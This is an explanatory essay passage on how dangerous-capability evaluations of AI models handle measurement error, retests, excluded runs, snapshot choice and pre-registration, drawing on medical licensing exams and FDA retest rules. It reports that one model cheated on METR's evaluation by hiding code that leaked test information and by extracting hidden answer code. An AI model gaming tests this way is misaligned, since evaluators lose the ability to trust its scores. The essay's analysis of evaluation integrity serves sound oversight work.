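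Yet Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding extra protections. The tests didn't provide strong evidence that Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon, but they made it plausible, and better evidence would have required harder tests. Someone who demanded proof that the model had crossed the threshold would have read the same evidence as a reason to release it without those protections. That person would have disagreed with Anthropic about who bears the burden of proof, but very little about the results.

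### Leaving room for later improvement

A guard band covers only the error in today's measurement. Gains from better elicitation after the test need a separate margin, because adding tasks reduces measurement error but not those later gains. Testers can shrink this second margin by eliciting the model better during the test, which leaves less improvement for others to find.

In METR's protocol, testers first calculate the score's interval, then adjust separately for later improvement. A developer that plans to publish a model's files needs a larger adjustment than one that keeps the model on its own servers and can test it again next month.

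Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that later elicitation adds 0.06 to a score. With a threshold of 0.80, the developer should worry about any model whose true score today is above 0.74. After subtracting the measurement margin of 0.05, it should accept only scores of about 0.69 or less. If the gain of 0.06 is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.04, the two errors combine to √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The acceptance limit then becomes:

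0.80 − 0.06 − 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66

A developer that reports only "a safety margin of 0.14" gives outsiders no way to challenge it. If the developer lists each part of the margin separately, a critic can point out that the tests already included fine-tuning, or that earlier models gained twice as much after release.

Google DeepMind builds in such a margin with alert thresholds. Under the policies it published in 2025, the company sets one for each early-warning test, at the point where a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of testing. The threshold has to be lower when models improve faster or tests are further apart. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the capability level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

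The European Commission published its Code of Practice on general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to apply a safety margin when they judge a model against that level. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for shortcomings in the assessment such as weak elicitation, and for safeguards that fail or that users get around. The Code doesn't prescribe the margin's size, so a signatory can choose 0.01 or 0.20 as long as it can justify the choice.

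According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the Code's third appendix also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That is, the result should reflect the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test, it should hold in real conditions, and others should be able to reproduce it. A score that shifts by 0.04 with a software update is not reproducible enough to support a decision that depends on a difference of 0.01.

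### When every new model is inside the margin

The main objection to wide margins is that they will flag every new model. Suppose each new generation scores 0.07 higher than the last. A developer that lowers its acceptance limit from 0.80 to 0.66 will add safeguards two generations early, restricting legitimate users for all that time. Flags also become routine. Anthropic, for example, has continued to treat its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities without claiming to have proved that they do.

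Running several tests makes the problem worse. A model with a true score of 0.70 is well below the threshold, and with a standard error of 0.03 it would pass the ruling-out rule about 95% of the time. But if the developer ran ten independent tests with the same rule, and failing any one of them triggered safeguards, the model would trigger them about 37% of the time. The developer could require more confidence before acting on a single test, or require several related tests to agree, but both changes would make it easier to miss a model that is dangerous in only one way.

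As with alarms from best-attempt scoring, the objection is weaker when successive models are more capable. A developer that has already built the filters also spends less to apply them again. The objection is much stronger for small, cheap models that score well on an easy test but could not help with an attack. For those models, a wide margin mostly shows the test is too easy, and narrowing the margin would not fix the test.

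When a score falls inside the margin, a developer can often do more testing before responding as it would to a score above the threshold. METR recommends this, but also warns that a developer under pressure has plenty of opportunity to design a new test that gives the result it wants. The developer could limit that risk by keeping temporary safeguards in place until the new result arrives, and by having outside experts approve the new test before anyone runs the model on it.

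## Who may repeat a test, and which runs count

A developer whose model scores 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 may want to run the evaluation again and hope for 0.79. Whether it may do so and which score counts can matter as much as the threshold.

Testers can repeat a test in three ways. They can give the model more attempts at each task within one evaluation, by choosing a larger k. They can rerun the whole evaluation on the same model. They can also evaluate a model that has changed since the last test, for example through further training. Reruns and tests of changed models need their own rules, because the people who order them already know an earlier result and may prefer a particular result the next time.

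### How licensing boards handle retakes

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps. Since July 2021, the USMLE programme has allowed each person up to four attempts at each Step. Someone who uses all four without passing can't apply for any other Step either. The programme set the limit to protect the integrity of the exam and to match the limits that most state medical boards already imposed. It had also seen data showing that people who made more than four attempts rarely got a licence.

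Candidates may also take the same Step no more than three times in 12 months, according to ECFMG (2026), which certifies doctors from foreign medical schools. A fourth attempt must come at least 12 months after the first and six months after the most recent. A candidate who failed on 15 January, 15 April and 15 September 2024 therefore had to wait until 15 March 2025 to try again. Incomplete attempts count towards the limits, so a candidate who leaves an exam that is going badly still uses up an attempt.

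Other boards are more lenient. *RCW 18.240.060 Examinations* (Washington State Legislature, 2007) allows applicants for one certified occupation three more exams after a first failure. After four failures, the state may cancel the application and require remedial education before another attempt. The California Acupuncture Board's older comparison, *Other Boards’ Policy Regarding Exam Retakes*, shows that rules varied widely within that state. Dentists who had failed three times needed 50 hours of coursework in each subject they failed, while nurses could retake their exam without limit if they waited 45 days each time.

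Many boards also give repeat candidates new questions. *If At First You Dont Succeed* (2015), a presentation by the company Alpine Testing Solutions, reports a net improvement of 6% when candidates answered the same question a second time. It recommends a different version of the exam for quick retakes. Otherwise a candidate may pass by remembering the questions.

#### Why boards limit attempts

Suppose a candidate is just below the standard and has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the candidate learns nothing between attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in four tries is:

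1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59

The table compares this person with a candidate just above the standard, who has an 80% chance of passing each time.

| Attempts allowed | Candidate just below the standard eventually passes | Candidate just above the standard never passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 89% | under 0.001% |

Retakes almost eliminate the risk of failing a qualified candidate but greatly increase the risk of passing an unqualified one. In an interview with Shaw (2021), the testing specialist Brett Foley explained that this happens even with very reliable exams, because an unqualified candidate needs to be lucky only once. He recommends waiting periods, remedial study, and a set of shorter exams, all of which a candidate must pass. With three exams and four attempts at each, the weaker candidate in the table would pass all three about 21% of the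 time, and the stronger one more than 99% of the time.

Since at least 1989, when Jason Millman wrote on the subject, researchers have studied how to set a pass mark when candidates may try more than once. Margolis and colleagues cite 2006 work by Clauser and others, who showed that wrong passes become more common when everyone taking an exam is a repeat candidate. This is to be expected, because more of the people in such a group are truly below the standard.

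*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) modelled three medical exams at Heidelberg University, using results from 147 students. Students had to pass all three and could retake each one twice. Each exam was fairly reliable on its own, yet about half of the students below the standard would eventually have passed all three, assuming they learned nothing between attempts.

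McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, studied a British exam for physicians that sets no limit on attempts. Their data covered 70,856 attempts at the first part by 39,335 people, one of whom had tried 26 times. Candidates' underlying performance kept improving up to at least the tenth attempt, so a cap would have stopped some of them while they were still getting better.

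A strict cap on attempts can also exclude people who were competent from the start. Someone who is fit to practise but has a 60% chance of passing on a given day would fail a single attempt 40% of the time and four in a row less than 3% of the time.

McManus and Ludka found little support for a fixed cap on attempts. But they also find unlimited attempts hard to justify, because luck plays a larger part as attempts increase. They suggest raising the pass mark with each attempt. Margolis and colleagues warn that applying different pass marks to different candidates may raise legal concerns about equal treatment.

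A board could avoid that problem by raising the pass mark for everyone. To keep the weaker candidate's overall chance of passing at 20% across four attempts, it would have to reduce the chance on each attempt to about 5%. On the respiratory care exam, where the standard error was about five questions, the board would have to require roughly four more correct answers. The higher pass mark would also lower the stronger candidate's chance of passing on each attempt from 80% to about 53%.

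### The same sum for a dangerous model

In a dangerous-capability test, the lucky result to worry about is a low score. Suppose a model is truly above the threshold, but each evaluation has a 20% chance of scoring it below. If the developer may run four independent evaluations and report the lowest score, the model escapes whenever at least one of them comes out low. The chance is again 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If any crossing counts, the model escapes only when all four evaluations miss it:

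0.2^4 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

The table adds a harmless model, which has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold in each evaluation.

| Rule | Dangerous model escapes | Harmless model triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 20% | 20% |
| Four evaluations, lowest score counts | 59% | 0.16% |
| Four evaluations, any crossing counts | 0.16% | 59% |
| Four evaluations, average score counts | 5% | 5% |

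A cap on repeat tests limits reruns that could clear a model, but not those that could flag it. Once a score crosses the threshold, a later low score doesn't cancel it. After a low score, anyone with access may test the model again, and the result counts if it crosses the threshold.

The drawback is the 59% chance of a false alarm in the last column, which applies to a harmless model close to the threshold. False alarms also add up for harmless models further away, just as they do when a developer runs many different tests. A model with a 5% chance of a false crossing in each evaluation would have a 64% chance of triggering safeguards at least once in twenty evaluations. A single crossing among twenty evaluations is therefore weaker evidence than a crossing in the only evaluation anyone ran, so both developers and outside testers should publish how many evaluations they ran.

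Averaging all four scores does much better than either extreme. (The 5% assumes the scores follow a bell curve, so the average of four has half the error of one.) But averaging works only if nobody leaves out a score and the developer can't keep adding evaluations until the average looks good.

The developer could also allow free reruns with fewer false alarms by having a crossing trigger temporary safeguards and one larger evaluation, with new tasks and a size fixed in advance. If this evaluation had four times as many tasks as the others and its result was final, a harmless model would end up with permanent restrictions only about 3% of the time, and a dangerous model would end up without them about 5% of the time. Since missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, the developer could lift the safeguards only if the larger evaluation, using a guard band, ruled out a crossing.

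All these figures assume that the evaluations are independent, but reruns with the same tasks and tools share many of their errors. If all four evaluations made exactly the same error, they would be no more informative than one, and the dangerous model would go undetected 20% of the time under every rule. Real reruns fall between these extremes. Reporting the lowest score therefore lets fewer dangerous models through than the table suggests, but counting any crossing also catches fewer of them.

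Waiting periods and remedial study give a human candidate time to learn, but a model with fixed weights learns nothing between tests. Its testers can learn how to elicit its capabilities better, so reruns by another team or with better tools are more valuable than exact repetitions. If a second evaluation crosses the threshold because the testers repaired a broken tool, the crossing isn't luck, and the developer shouldn't average the new score with the earlier one.

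### Testing a drug until it passes

Drug laboratories are a closer precedent than exams. A manufacturer tests samples from each batch before selling it, and a result outside the permitted range suggests that the batch is bad. The manufacturer loses money by throwing a batch away, so it has a reason to keep testing until it gets a passing result.

The best-known case is *U.S. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), which Judge Alfred Wolin decided in a federal court in New Jersey. The government argued that a batch of drugs should fail after one failed result unless the company could show the result was invalid. Barr, a maker of generic drugs, argued that one failure among many tests didn't mean the batch had failed. Wolin rejected the government's position as extreme but put firm limits on retesting, in an opinion often called the *Wolin Judgement*.

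He required a company to investigate before it retests, and what it may do next depends on what it finds. If the laboratory made a mistake, a limited retest replaces the faulty result. If the investigation is inconclusive, the company must retest more extensively and weigh the new results together with the original one. If something went wrong in manufacturing, the first result was genuine, and further tests can't improve the drug. The company must also decide in advance when testing will end, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point.

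Judge Wolin didn't set a fixed number of retests, but he said that after one unexplained failure, 3 passes in 4 tests or 5 in 6 would not be enough to overcome it, while 7 in 8 possibly would. If a borderline batch passes half the time, then after its first failure it would pass three retests in a row 12.5% of the time, five about 3% of the time, and seven less than 1% of the time.

He was also wary of averages. If the permitted range is 90 to 110 and the results are 89, 89 and 92, the average of 90 passes even though two of the three tests failed. He thought such a batch needed more testing. He thought averaging made more sense for microbiological tests, whose results naturally vary more than those of chemical tests. AI evaluations are noisy too, so it is reasonable to average repeated scores on the same test, but not scores for different weapons.

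The US drug regulator's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (FDA, 2022), is not legally binding. It advises companies to blame a failed result on the laboratory only after an investigation has clearly established what went wrong there. Staff should check unexpected results before discarding the material they tested. If they already know a test is invalid, they shouldn't finish it just to see the result.

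AI testers could adopt all of this advice by keeping the transcripts of suspicious runs and stopping a run as soon as they find a serious bug, instead of waiting to see whether the score is convenient. The FDA also expects laboratory errors to be relatively rare, and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, equipment or work. By the same reasoning, a developer that blames software bugs for three out of ten threshold crossings should also doubt its low scores.

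The trade publication Pink Sheet reports that a consent order later required Barr to tell the FDA about failed results on products it reintroduced, unless clear documentation showed a laboratory error. Barr had to report within 30 days of the initial result, even if it didn't know the cause. An AI developer under a similar order would report every threshold crossing, including those it thought it could explain.

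The comparison is limited because a drug company can throw away one batch and make another by the same process, while an AI developer may have only one model to sell that year. The developer therefore has a stronger motive to retest, and regulators would have a harder time making it accept a false alarm.

### Leaving out runs

Testers can also change a score without repeating a test, by choosing which runs to count. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same runs.

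| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

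If a developer had set a threshold at 60 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on how METR counted cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for the tasks where it cheated, although it might have solved some of them honestly. Counting it as success assumes the model would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

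METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A better test would close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. For a cybersecurity threshold, though, testers should keep the original transcripts as evidence, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is a small example of the ability they are testing for.

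Under METR's 2024 guidelines, testers who exclude or repeat runs must not use that discretion to lower the total score. Counting cheating as failure did lower the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, by a factor of more than 20, but this is METR's standard method, so METR didn't choose it after seeing this model's results. Testers still have some discretion, because recognising cheating takes judgement. METR also published the estimates under the other two treatments, which let readers see how much depended on the choice.

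Suppose a developer reports an average score of 0.76 over eight runs, below its threshold of 0.80. It made ten runs but excluded two, citing "infrastructure problems". If those two scored 0.95 and 0.97, the average over all ten is 0.80 and the model has reached the threshold. The problems may have been real, but a crash usually prevents a model from finishing its work, so it explains a low score better than a high one.

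### Which version to test, and when to test again

A developer usually has many snapshots of a model, and it can choose a convenient one to test as easily as it can choose a convenient run to report. Under METR's guidelines, testers should use the best-performing version, but they may run only some of the candidates if they explain why they expect those to do best. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" one.

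Taking the highest score brings back the problem of luck. If five snapshots are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 0.03, the highest of the five will be about 0.035 too high on average. A model with a true score of 0.77 would often cross a threshold of 0.80. Taking the lowest score would underestimate capability by the same amount, which is more dangerous. Testers can avoid both errors by choosing the strongest snapshot on a separate set of practice tasks and then running the real test on that snapshot.

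Developers update models too often to repeat every test each time, so safety policies set conditions for a new assessment. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's original policy, from 2024, aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic now relies partly on a regular schedule of Risk Reports.

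Testers can reuse part of an earlier assessment if the changes are small. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. It judged the new model to be such a step. Nothing critical had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access and use. METR still measured the model's time horizon at about 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which fit the existing trend.

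This approach saves work, but small increases add up. If each update raises a score by 0.02 and the developer compares it only with the previous one, five updates add 0.10 without any of them looking important. Testers should therefore compare a new version with the last one that went through a full evaluation.

A developer could also get around the limit on reruns by making a trivial change to a model that has crossed the threshold, calling the result a new model, and testing it afresh. Four such updates would give a dangerous model the same 59% chance of being wrongly cleared as four reruns. To prevent this, an updated model could keep its predecessor's status unless the developer had a good reason to expect a loss of ability, such as a much smaller size, and confirmed the loss with a test large enough to rule out that the new model crosses the threshold.

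#### Tasks the model has seen before

People who retake a test need new questions because they remember the old ones. A fixed model normally keeps no memory between runs, so testers can reuse tasks when they rerun an evaluation, though new tasks would still reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. But a later model may have trained on published tasks or on transcripts of earlier evaluations.

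METR's guidelines forbid training on solutions to test tasks and recommend filtering out training documents that may contain them. Leaked solutions usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. This matters even to people who worry mainly about missed dangers, because it gives the developer an excuse to dismiss any high score. Testers can keep some tasks private and check whether the model does equally well on them.

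METR also recommends checking the whole procedure on an older reference model. A shift in that model's score suggests that the test has changed.

### Registering the plan and logging the runs

On public AI leaderboards, developers can sometimes test privately and choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could withhold results they didn't like. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

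If all 27 versions were equally good, the best result would be, on average, about two standard errors above their true level. The versions probably did differ, so a company that chose the best one would gain some real quality as well as luck. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest result instead. With a standard error of 0.03, the lowest of 27 scores for a model whose true score was 0.84 would average about 0.78, which is below a threshold of 0.80.

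Nobody can detect this from the published score alone. Outsiders would also need a plan the developer registered before testing and a log of everything it then ran. The plan would specify the threshold score, the model snapshot and other test settings, the number of evaluations, when testers may exclude a run, and what happens if a score crosses the threshold.

| What outsiders want to check | Record they would need |
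|---|---|
| Whether the developer ran more evaluations than it reported | A log of every evaluation it started, including incomplete ones |
| Whether it left out high-scoring runs | The score of each excluded run, with the reason and the transcript |
| Whether it chose a snapshot for its low score | A dated plan that names the snapshot |
| Whether the test changed between evaluations | Version numbers for the tasks, grader and software |

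The log should include incomplete evaluations for the same reason that incomplete attempts count in the medical exam. Otherwise, a developer that sees several early successes could stop the evaluation before it produces a score. Testers also need to preserve the log. Washington's law requires the state to keep exam papers for at least a year after it publishes the results, and AI testers could keep transcripts for at least as long as the model is in use.

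Some details would have to stay secret because a plan for a biology test may contain dangerous information. The developer could deposit the full plan with a government institute and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone who later received the plan could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the text.

Registration shouldn't stop testers from exploring, because good elicitation takes many trial runs and nobody can predict all of them. The log could mark these runs as practice, as long as they use practice tasks. If the model crosses the threshold while testers are experimenting on the real test tasks, that result should count, because an exploratory run can reveal a dangerous ability just as well as an official one.

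A developer could still leave runs out of its own log. An outside auditor could compare the log with records of computer use, but could easily miss a few short runs among a large company's other work. Staff would have to falsify a record to hide a run, which is more serious than leaving a number out of a report.

Outside testers may also need the developer's permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A developer with that right could commission four outside evaluations and allow only the most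 reassuring one to appear. Contracts could prevent this by guaranteeing that testers may publish how many evaluations they ran and how many crossed the threshold, even if every other detail stays confidential.
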